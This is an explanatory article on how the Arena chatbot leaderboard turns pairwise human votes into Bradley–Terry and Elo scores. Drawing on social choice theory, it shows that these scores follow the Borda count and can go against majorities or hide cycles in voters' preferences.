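# Chatbot leaderboards as elections: what Bradley–Terry and Elo rankings do when voters disagree

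## How votes on chatbot answers become a ranking

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many leaderboards use tests with known answers. A prominent exception uses votes. Visitors to a website ask a question, read two answers and pick the better one, and the site's operators combine millions of these choices into a single ranking. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and the company that now runs it calls it Arena.

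Any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking is a voting rule, even if it wasn't designed as one. Arena's makers took theirs from statistics and chess. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences into a collective one, have long examined what such rules do when people disagree. Applying their work to Arena requires knowing what a vote there is and how it is used.

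### One battle

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure, which has changed only in part since. A user types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side with the names hidden. The user votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Users who can't decide after one exchange can keep chatting with both models. The site reveals the names only after the vote. Each comparison is called a battle. The designers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a grading standard.

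Votes count toward the ranking only if the models' names were hidden, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Users can also choose the two models themselves, but those votes don't count.

Two later changes affect what a vote means. Since May 2025, users have been able to vote and then continue the same conversation with a new randomly drawn pair of models. Both new models receive the previous winner's answer as context, so a model may have to continue a rival's work (LMArena, 2025). About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation, and the longest chain had 118 votes. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own company had produced the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to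 its statistical fit to keep both out of the scores.

Arena also discards some votes. It trims repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of submissions, and drops conversations in which the user tries to get a model to reveal its name (under 4%). Since September 2025 it has excluded users whose voting pattern is statistically anomalous.

To test the quality of the remaining votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles, with time to check facts. The students agreed with the crowd in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Careless voting explains most of the difference between those two ranges. The students disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that have no right answer, and more careful voting would not eliminate that disagreement.

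Some tables on the site work differently. Since July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also published rankings from reward models, which are programs based on past votes that stand in for voters. Its leaderboards for AI agents use signs such as retries and corrections. The votes on text answers are the oldest part of the project, and researchers have had several releases of them to study.

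### What the public data record

The first large release came from LMSYS (2023), the research group where the project began, and holds 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023. Each row has the two model names, the text, the vote, the language, the time and an anonymised user ID.

LMArena's July 2025 release is larger, with 140,000 conversations, but it has an ID only for each conversation, not for each voter. Researchers can therefore link votes within a conversation, assuming one person cast them, but not across conversations. The key fields cover the models, the outcome, the whole conversation, counts of length and formatting, and tags for task categories such as mathematics, creative writing and coding. LMArena does not list language or time among those fields, though its analysis of the same battles breaks them down by both. Slightly more than half are in English, and the rest are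 in over 100 languages. According to *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the release, it contains 128,287 comparisons among 53 models, and the same prompt almost never appears with more than one pair of models.

Arena separately publishes the history of its scores, which shows how a model's score has changed over time but doesn't include individual votes.

### From wins to scores

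Arena converts votes into scores with a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i a single number, its score sᵢ, and sets the chance that i beats j by the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The logarithm of the odds that model i beats model j equals the difference between their scores, sᵢ − sⱼ, so equal scores give an even chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these odds, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points.

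The scores can't be observed directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula assigns a probability to each recorded result. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record, and Arena chooses the scores that make it as large as possible. In practice this is a logistic regression in which each battle is a row with +1 for one model, −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. Clayton notes in a blog post on the method that Chatbot Arena's creators used a standard software routine for it.

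Leaderboards print the result on the Elo scale, which chess players know. Here a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

One unit of s is worth about 174 Elo points. If A and B are the only models and A wins 64 battles out of 100, the odds are 64 to 36, their logarithm is 0.575, and A leads by 100 points. A 50-point lead means a win rate of about 57%, and a 10-point lead means just over 51%. Leads add up, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A is 200 above C. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A wins 76% of its battles with C, whether or not voters have ever compared the two.

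LMArena computes its rankings with a software package called *Arena-Rank*, which includes a worked example on the 140,000-conversation release. In that example, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks tenth with 1061. The 63-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 59% for Pro, so Flash should win about four in ten battles between them.

### Why Arena gave up vote-by-vote Elo

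At first the site used the Elo system proper, which shares the win-probability formula and differs in how it arrives at the ratings. Arpad Elo's method updates two players after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted win probability, and K scales the rating change. If K = 32 and models A and B both start at 1000 points, a win for A moves them to 1016 and 984. If B wins the next vote, it gains a little more than 17 points because its win was slightly unexpected, which leaves A at about 998.5 and B at about 1001.5. Each model has won once, but B is ahead because its win came second.

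Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post announcing the switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry, gives two reasons why language models are different. Most models stay fixed once released, and the site has the complete record of battles, so it doesn't need to process them one at a time. Elo ratings had also varied with the order of the votes. To steady them, the team had been averaging over 1,000 random reorderings of the data, which produced stable scores but margins of error that were too wide. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once gave almost the same ranking with better margins of error.

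Because the ranking method assumes that models stay fixed, LMSYS had to list different versions of a model separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS considered that users might prefer the older version, that the two versions might have faced different opponents, or that the site's users and their prompts might have changed over the summer. The March version still did well after LMSYS brought it back and collected 1,000 new votes. Even so, LMSYS had acknowledged early on that a score might reflect who was voting and what they asked.

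The statistical case for the switch assumes that each model has a true score, and that these scores account for every pair's win rate. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that when true scores exist, the fit to all the data settles on them, while the vote-by-vote rating never does. Much of what follows depends on whether that assumption holds.

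### Which models meet, and how much each vote weighs

A site that drew every pair of chatbots equally often would waste votes on pairs whose winner is already clear. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed favouring the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the margin of error. In a simulation based on real scores, estimating the win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random drawing. The saving was small for the scores themselves, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

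Arena's current policy is simpler. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models have a "typically uniform" chance of being drawn, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), gave the example of sampling new or leading models more often. At least one model in each battle must be public, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

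Some pairs therefore meet far more often than others, and Arena corrects for this with inverse-probability weights, dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the chance that the site would draw that pair. If A meets B ten times as often as it meets C, each A–B vote counts a tenth as much as an A–C vote, so B and C have equal influence on A's score. Arena introduced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025 and noted that it widens the margins of error.

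The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation, so a model's best-fitting score depends on the mix of opponents it has met. If the formula held exactly, the score would be the same on average whichever opponents the model had met, and the weights would be unnecessary.

Arena's policy states that, because of reweighting, the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is a fair claim about how pairs are chosen, but the weights don't correct for who votes or what they ask. They also can't make up for battles that never took place, such as those between a new model and one that Arena retired a year earlier. The fit has to compare those models through common opponents.

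### Ties and margins of error

The formula does not allow for ties. In 2023, LMSYS handled them by counting each tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. Arena does not restate a rule for ties in its current FAQ or leaderboard policy.

The way ties are counted changes the gaps between scores. If A wins 40 battles, B wins 20 and 40 end in ties, counting ties as half-wins gives A 60% of the points and a lead of 70 in the ratings, while dropping them gives A two thirds of the remaining votes and a lead of 120. Counting ties as half-wins makes each tie evidence that two models are close in strength, but a user may also press "tie" because the question was so easy that any model could answer it. The converted chats that Arena now includes contain only decisive votes, because Arena leaves out those in which the user skipped. The lack of ties should push scores somewhat further apart, as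 in the example. When Arena announced the change, it listed corrections for position and for company, but none for the lack of ties.

Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in a finite number of votes. The site first computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores on many random resamples of the data. Since July 2025 it has used a closed formula that gives nearly identical intervals with much less computation. Chiang and colleagues chose "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The interval then shows the uncertainty in the best-fitting score. A narrow interval is not evidence that a single score describes the chatbot well.

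Arena uses the intervals to derive a rank spread for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the Arena-Rank example, OpenAI's o3 is fourth, with an interval from 1073 to 1086. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above that, but eight of the other nine models in the top ten, including Gemini, have intervals that reach above 1073. So o3 could be anywhere from second to ninth, counting just those ten.

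These intervals assume that the votes are a random sample. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched instead for the votes that most affect the ranking. Removing 0.003% of all votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, since they picked the votes for their influence, but it shows how thin a lead at the top can be.

### The vocabulary of voting

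Social choice theory starts from something Arena never sees, a complete ranking from every voter. The list of these rankings is the preference profile. Here is one for three voters and three models:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | A | B | C |
| Translator | B | C | A |
| Novelist | A | C | B |

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns such a profile, or votes drawn from it, into one ranking. Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and the model that more voters prefer beats the other. A model that beats every other model this way is called a Condorcet winner. Here that is A, which beats both B and C by two votes to one.

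Another approach is to average each model's share of wins against all the others, counting each opponent equally. This average is called the Borda score, and it is closely related to what a Bradley–Terry fit computes. A takes two thirds of the votes against B and two thirds against C, so its Borda score is 67%. B gets 50% and C gets 33%, so this method also puts A first.

Now suppose the novelist swaps her top two, ranking C first, A second and B third. A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A, all by two to one. This is a majority cycle. Whichever model is ranked first, a majority of voters prefer another. Each voter's preferences are coherent, and the cycle appears only when they are combined. The three models tie with Borda scores of 50% each.

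Finally, suppose C's maker withdraws it. A and B were tied, but A's Borda score is now 67% and B's is 33%, even though no voter has changed their opinion of either. So Borda scoring violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two models not depend on which other models are on the list. This matters in practice on a leaderboard that gains several new models a week.

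### Where the comparison with an election strains

In an ordinary ranked election, each voter submits a full ballot, but almost nobody on Arena comes close to comparing every pair of models. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, while the site's 50 models made 1,225 possible pairs. The average user had therefore voted on about 0.2% of the pairs. Some users vote much more, because the site invites people to vote as often as they like.

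These fragmentary votes are enough to estimate what share of all votes A wins against B, but not to recover the profile, which is the set of every voter's full ranking. An even split between A and B may mean that everyone finds the two about equal, or that half the users firmly prefer A and the other half B. Both cases produce the same win rate. The user IDs in the 2023 release help somewhat to distinguish them, but only for the few people who voted often. The 2025 release has no user IDs.

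Voters on Arena also write the prompts, so a programmer who votes for A and a novelist who votes for B may not disagree about anything. Their votes may differ because their prompts did. Voters also judge only one sample of each model's output. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the losing model might have given a better answer to the same prompt on another try. Part of the disagreement in the data is this noise, which more votes will average out. The rest comes from lasting differences between people and between tasks, which more votes will only measure more precisely.

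In June 2026 Arena, which began as a research project, reported more than 10 million monthly users and a total of over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026), and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations. The customers for these evaluations include the laboratories that Arena ranks. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

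## What rule Bradley–Terry applies when voters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula describes voters who share one scale of quality and apply it with some noise. Arena's software can also fit the formula to votes from people who want different things from a chatbot. There is then no single scale to estimate, but the software still produces a ranking. If every pair of models counts equally, this ranking orders the models by their Borda scores, so the leaderboard is an election by the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed to the French Academy of Sciences in the eighteenth century.

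Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this in a slightly different setting, the reward models that developers use to steer a chatbot's training. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but doesn't enter the fit, such as the voter's identity or purpose. On Arena, the prompt is also hidden context, because the overall ranking doesn't account for what the user asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Rajkumar and Agarwal published similar results in 2014, without hidden context. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also credit Anderson and colleagues (2009).

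### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Let pᵢⱼ be the share of votes between models i and j that i wins, with a tie as half a win. This share pools all kinds of voter. If 60% of voters always prefer i and 40% always prefer j, pᵢⱼ is 0.6. Suppose also that every pair has met equally often. The fit then chooses the scores that maximise

Σ [ pᵢⱼ log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + pⱼᵢ log σ(sⱼ − sᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry chance of winning with a score advantage of x. A small increase in one model's score sᵢ changes this sum at the rate

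Σⱼ [ pᵢⱼ − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) ]

where j runs over i's opponents. At the maximum the rate must be zero for every model, so

Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

The left side is the total wins the scores predict for model i, and the right side is its actual total. The fit matches every model's total, though its predictions can be wrong for every pair.

If model a has a higher fitted score than model b, the formula gives a better odds than b against any third model, and better than even odds against b itself. So a's predicted total is higher than b's, and because predicted totals equal actual totals, a's actual total is higher too. Dividing these totals by the number of opponents gives the Borda scores, so ranking models by fitted score produces the same order as ranking them by Borda score. This argument does not assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is true of the voters.

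It does assume that a best fit exists. If one model won all its votes, its score would grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't change the order. They also ran a simulation in which a coin flip hidden from the learner made some options either very valuable or worthless. The fitted scores stayed close to the Borda scores but differed from the options' average value.

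The same paper shows that a model's Borda score is the share of rivals that a voter ranks below it, averaged over voters. For example, a voter who ranks a model above 40 of its 50 rivals contributes a score of 80% to that average.

### Five voters

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which this rule's result differs from the majority's preference. The paper uses "Elo" to mean the Bradley–Terry fit to all votes at once.

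| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Three | C | A | B |

Three of the five voters rank C first, and it beats both A and B by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A beats B by five votes to zero. When every voter judges every pair, each model takes part in ten votes, and A wins seven, C six and B two. Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins in this case, so it puts A first. On the Elo scale, A leads C by about 53 points and C leads B by about 215.

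| Contest | Actual share of votes | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 40% | 58% |
| C against B | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points. The fit underestimates A's win rate against B and overestimates it against C, but the errors cancel, so A's total is still correct at 1.4 wins out of two contests. The same happens for the other two models. Collecting more votes in the same proportions, even five million, would leave the scores unchanged and only narrow the confidence intervals around A's lead, even though three in five voters reject that lead.

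If B's maker withdraws it, only the contest between A and C remains, and C leads by 70 points. B came last, but including it put A ahead of C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five voters, choosing between colours, to show that training on a Bradley–Terry reward model violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

This can also happen while B stays on the list. Suppose B's maker improves it until the three C voters prefer it to A, making their ranking C, B, A. A now wins only four votes of ten while C still wins six, so C takes first place even though no voter has changed their opinion of A against C.

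Adding models can have the opposite effect. Suppose B is a smaller model from A's maker, similar in style, and the maker releases a second one that voters rank right beside it. A now wins 80% of its votes on average and C still wins 60%. Each further sibling raises A's average and leaves C's unchanged, because two of the five voters prefer B to C and nobody prefers B to A. A model that everybody ranks last could not do this, because it would add the same certain win to both. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Procaccia and colleagues found in 2025 that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry fit can protect it against near-copies. That would be a different correction from Arena's, which concerns how often pairs meet.

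### When some pairs count more than others

The proof needed every pair to carry the same weight. If i and j have met nᵢⱼ times, the condition for the best fit becomes

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

Each model's predicted wins still equal its actual wins over the battles it fought. But two models may now have fought different mixes of opponents, so the model with more wins may not get the higher score, and the Bradley–Terry ranking need not match the Borda ranking.

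How often the site draws each pair can change the ranking, even when the voters stay the same. With the five voters, A leads C by 53 points if the site draws every pair equally often. If it draws A against C ten times as often as either of the other pairs, their direct contest dominates the fit and C leads A by 54 points.

Arena's inverse-probability weights are meant to remove this dependence on the schedule. To the extent that they equalise all pairs, they restore the Borda order. Removing the dependence is a real gain, but it doesn't bring the ranking closer to what majorities want. In this example, the lopsided schedule happened to put the majority's choice first. The weights return A to the lead by giving the three pairs equal influence again.

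Weighting can't make up for pairs of models that never met. Suppose four models, W, X, Y and Z, are released in that order, and each meets only the models released just before and after it. Half the voters rank them W, Z, Y, X and the other half X, W, Z, Y. Every voter prefers W to Z. But voters split evenly on W against X and on X against Y, so the fit gives W, X and Y equal scores, and it places Z far above all three because Z wins all its battles with Y. If all six pairs had met equally often, W would have ranked first. This case is contrived, but it shows that comparing models through a chain of intermediate ones can contradict a preference that every voter shares.

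The corrections that Arena added in 2026 also weaken the link to Borda slightly. The fit now adjusts for the advantage a model has when it continues a chat that its own company began. As intended, two models with the same score can therefore have different predicted totals if one had that advantage more often. The effect on the order should be small unless such battles are common and the bias is large.

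Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general account of what the fit finds when the formula is wrong. For each pair, let p be the actual share of votes for one model and q the share that the fitted scores predict. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability stands in for another, is

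D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals p and grows as the gap between them widens. The fit provably minimises the average of D over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often voters compared it. The result is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real votes, but which model is closest depends on the mix of comparisons. If some set of scores matches every pair exactly, the fit finds it regardless of the mix.

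They also state that such a match requires each model to have a positive strength, with the odds of any contest equal to the ratio of the two strengths. The odds for A against B must therefore equal the odds for A against C multiplied by the odds for C against B. The five voters' results are far from meeting this condition. The odds are 2 to 3 for A against C and 3 to 2 for C against B, so the formula requires an even contest between A and B, but A won five to nil. The best fit predicts A against C less accurately to come closer to that unanimous result. A's 53-point lead comes from a slight improvement in D, which, summed over the three pairs, is 0.333 at the best fit and 0.348 at the best scores that hold A and C level.

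### Unanimity, majorities and groups

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by checking which requirements, called axioms, each rule meets. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) does this for the way developers fit reward models. Its main finding is that Bradley–Terry fits fail two basic axioms, and only one of those failures carries over to a leaderboard.

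A leaderboard fit does meet the unanimity axiom, also called Pareto optimality, which requires A to rank above B if every voter prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry ranking of a fixed list always satisfies this when all pairs have equal weight. Anyone who prefers B to a third model also prefers A to that model, because they prefer A to B. So A does at least as well as B against every third model, wins every vote against B, and has the higher Borda score.

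Ge and colleagues reach the opposite result because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has voted on. In their setting, the model represents each answer as a list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of them, so answers with similar numbers must get similar scores. Their counterexample has three well-separated answers that voters disagree about, and a near-copy of each. All voters prefer one of the copies to its original, but the disputed comparisons largely determine the weights, and those weights put the copy slightly below the original. Hollender and Kraiczy found that this failure remains possible with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with a single hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up, if their parameters are bounded. They also show that the failure can't happen with three answers that don't lie on one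 line, since a weighted sum can then produce any differences in score.

On a leaderboard each model has its own score, which the fit can adjust freely, so the failure of unanimity doesn't carry over. Ge and colleagues note that the fit with unrestricted scores follows the Borda count, which respects unanimity. They also prove that no linear reward model based only on majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. This result depends on the weighted sum too, since on an ordinary list Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each model beats by majority, meets both of their main axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm for linear reward models that violates both axioms less often than the Bradley–Terry fit. These findings may matter more for the newer rankings that Arena derives from reward models, although the proofs don't establish how the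 large networks used in practice behave.

The failure to follow majorities does carry over. Ge and colleagues require that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return that ranking. For the five voters this ranking is C, A, B, which three of them hold exactly, but the fit returns A, C, B. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) had already found that fits to a fixed list could go against the majority, but according to Ge and colleagues that result relied on some pairs having more comparisons than others. Ge and colleagues' own proof used equal numbers of comparisons but required scores to be weighted sums. The five-voter example has equal numbers of comparisons and no restriction on the scores, so the failure comes from the rule itself.

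The same example shows that the fit is not Condorcet consistent, meaning that it doesn't always rank a Condorcet winner first. But it always ranks a Condorcet winner above at least one other model. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the votes against each rival, so its Borda score is above 50%, while the scores of all the models average 50%. By the same reasoning, a model that loses every majority contest can't come first. On a long list, a Condorcet winner could still finish well below first place.

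Another axiom, which Ge and colleagues call separability, requires that if programmers as a group rank A above C, and novelists do too, the combined ranking also puts A above C. Borda scores satisfy it because a model's score in the whole population is the average of its scores in the groups, weighted by group size. Ge and colleagues point out that Copeland's rule violates it, so a rule that follows majorities may lack a property that the Borda count has. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

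Unequal weights can also break this property. Suppose A and C each battle only D. Among programmers, A wins 9 of 10 battles and C wins 80 of 100. Among novelists, A wins 30 of 100 and C wins 2 of 10. A's win rate is ten percentage points higher than C's in both groups. Pooled, however, A has won 39 of 110 and C 82 of 110, so the fit puts C well ahead. Something like this could happen if a site changed how it draws pairs while its audience was changing. Weights based on the chances of drawing each pair at the time of the vote would put A back in front.

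### Breadth of support or a majority

Whether A or C deserves first place among the five voters depends on how we interpret B's position. Two voters rank B between A and C, which puts A two places above C. The other three rank A directly below C. Borda scoring adds up these distances, so A beats C by four (2 × 2) to three (3 × 1). In effect, it treats distance in a ranking as a sign of how strongly the voter feels.

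That can be sensible if B stands for a wide range of ordinary chatbots. Someone who puts C below all of them probably dislikes it, while someone who puts A just behind C would hardly mind using A. A firm buying one chatbot for a mixed staff has good reason to choose A, which is everyone's first or second choice, over C, which two in five employees like least. Majority contests don't measure this breadth of support. But if B is a near-copy of A, its place between A and C isn't evidence of how strongly anyone feels, and A's advantage depends only on how many similar products its maker has listed.

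Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the fit ranks models by their average value to users if individual users depart from that average at random, independently and by the same pattern for every model. Some unusual patterns are exceptions. A specialised model would break the same-pattern condition, because opinions of it vary much more than opinions of a generalist. The paper gives an example with three options, here called P, Q and R. In it, 60% of users value P at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Q at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values R at 2. P has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for Q, and 60% of users rank it first. But its Borda score is 60% and Q's is 65%, so the fit puts Q at the top. A defender of Borda can't justify this result by putting total benefit ahead of the majority's preference, because both favour P.

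Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it counterintuitive for a system to return one option when most people rank another first. They propose replacing the Bradley–Terry fit in chatbot training with a rule that can never do this. Lanctot and colleagues designed a ranking method to place Condorcet winners first.

There is also a practical argument for Borda. Arena has only each pair's share of the votes, not full rankings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only positional rule (one that awards points by rank) that can be computed from such shares. For example, two voters with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B split evenly on every pair, as do two voters with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. Counting first places would separate the two cases, since A has none in the first and one in the second, but the pairwise shares are the same in both. The proof excludes other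 positional rules but not Copeland's rule and other majority rules, which also need only the pairwise shares.

Theorists have long known that Borda gives voters a reason to vote insincerely, because it uses the whole list. Someone who wants C to finish above A can help by voting for B over A, even if they prefer A's answer. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which makes this harder unless the user can recognise a model by its style.

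Pairwise votes can't support a voting rule based only on strength of benefit, though such a rule would avoid the dispute between breadth and majorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, the first of which has a value of 0 for every user. In one case, the second option has a value of 3 for half the users and −1 for the other half, so it is better on average. In another case, those values are 1 and −3, so it is worse on average. The votes split evenly in both cases, so we can't determine which case is real by counting votes.

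## Majority cycles and other failures of the one-score assumption

In the five-voter example, the fit contradicted a majority even though the majorities formed an order. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which case every possible ranking contradicts at least one of them, and a list of scores can't show that this has happened.

### How consistent voters produce a cycle

Suppose three groups use a chatbot site, and everyone within a group has the same ranking.

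| Group | Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 40% | A, B, C |
| Translators | 35% | B, C, A |
| Novelists | 25% | C, A, B |

Programmers and novelists both prefer A to B, so A beats B in 65% of their battles. Programmers and translators prefer B to C, so B beats C in 75%. Translators and novelists prefer C to A, so C beats A in 60%. Each majority is a different pair of groups, so no group agrees with all three majorities.

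With these three rankings, a cycle appears whatever the exact shares, as long as every group has less than half the voters. If the programmers grow to 51%, A also beats C, and the majority results match the programmers' ranking.

Consistent voters can only produce a cycle of limited strength, however. Any single ranking agrees with only one or two of the claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three winning shares can therefore add up to at most 200%, as they do here, and the smallest can't exceed two thirds. A cycle in which every contest is completely one-sided, as in rock-paper-scissors, would need voters who contradict themselves or a different crowd for each pair. The crowds could differ on Arena, where A might meet B mostly in a month when programmers dominate the site.

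### What the scores show instead

No three scores can represent the cycle, because A's would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. If the three pairs count equally, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, 12 Elo points ahead of A, and C last, 47 points behind A. B comes first because it has the highest Borda score, even though 65% of voters prefer A to B.

| Contest | Actual share of votes | Share the fit predicts |
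|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 48% |
| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

The fit underestimates each of the three majorities by 17 percentage points and, as with the five voters, the errors cancel in each model's total. When pairs have equal weight, the scores depend only on those totals, so the circular part of the votes does not affect the scores.

If the groups are equal in size, all three models tie, as in the earlier cycle of three voters. The leaderboard then looks the same as it would if users couldn't tell the models apart. Only the head-to-head results can distinguish the two situations. Some voting rules produce a ranking from circular results, for example by ignoring the narrowest majority, but they also need the head-to-head results.

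### A consistent order with inconsistent odds

Bradley–Terry can also be wrong when there is no cycle, because it requires A's lead over C to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A wins 55% of its contests with B, B wins 52% with C, and A wins 90% with C. The majorities consistently rank the models A, B, C. But a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points and 52% to a lead of 14. A should therefore lead C by 49 points and win 57% of their contests, whereas a 90% win rate requires a lead of 382 points.

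A fit to these three results predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. This is below the actual rate, and it would be lower still if the fit didn't overstate the other two win rates, at 67% for A over B and 64% for B over C. When Lanctot and colleagues put ten copies of B on the list, the predicted win rate for A over C dropped to 63%, because most of A's and C's contests were then against copies of B.

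This failure is milder than a cycle because there is still an order that agrees with every majority. The fit may recover that order but get the gaps between scores wrong. It may also get the order wrong, as it did with the five voters, whose odds no single set of scores could match either.

### How common theory expects cycles to be

Calculations of how often cycles occur usually start from an assumption called impartial culture, under which each voter's ranking is an independent random draw and every ranking is equally likely. Three voters can rank three models in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12, or 5.6%, produce cycles. With a very large number of voters, the chance rises to about 8.8%. It also rises with the number of models, and with enough models it is almost certain that none beats all the others.

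These figures are a poor guide to Arena, because impartial culture assumes that no model is better than any other. Even a slight majority preference changes the result. If 51% of users prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C and 52% prefer A to C, the chance that a sample shows a cycle instead of that order falls toward zero as the sample grows. A cycle that persists over millions of votes must exist in the population's preferences, as it does with the programmers, translators and novelists. Some patterns of disagreement make cycles impossible, such as when users differ only in how long they like answers to be and each prefers the models closest to their ideal length.

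Leaderboards list models of very different quality, and most users can presumably see the larger differences. In theory, cycles should therefore be rare and occur mainly among models of similar strength.

Cycles can also appear by chance when models are close. If three models are exactly equal, each of their three contests can go either way. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so, leaving aside exact ties, a quarter of all samples contain one, however many votes each sample has. If the models differ slightly, chance cycles become rare only when there are enough votes to detect the differences. Suppose that, among all voters, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%. With 25 votes per pair, about 15% of samples show a cycle. With 401 votes per pair, about one in 2,000 does. A cycle in a small sample is weak evidence that one exists among all voters.

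### Cycles in the Arena votes

The most direct evidence from human votes on chatbots is Lanctot and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 release, which covers 20 models. They counted each battle as a vote and applied four voting rules based on majority contests. The resulting rankings mostly agreed with the site's Elo ratings. GPT-4 beat all 19 other models, Claude beat the remaining 18, and each of the next three models beat every model ranked below it.

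They did find a cycle near the bottom of the rankings, among three small models. Gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes, RWKV beat chatglm-6b by 20, and chatglm beat gpt4all by 2. Their table of vote margins covers the nine lowest-ranked models, and every cycle in it depends on chatglm's win over gpt4all. If gpt4all had won instead, the nine would have formed a consistent order apart from one tied pair.

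A margin of two votes is weak evidence, since twenty tosses of a fair coin produce a margin at least that large more than 80% of the time. The release therefore doesn't show that the cycle existed among the site's users as well as in the sample. The cycle did occur where one would be expected in theory, among models close in strength, and two of the three contests were nearly even.

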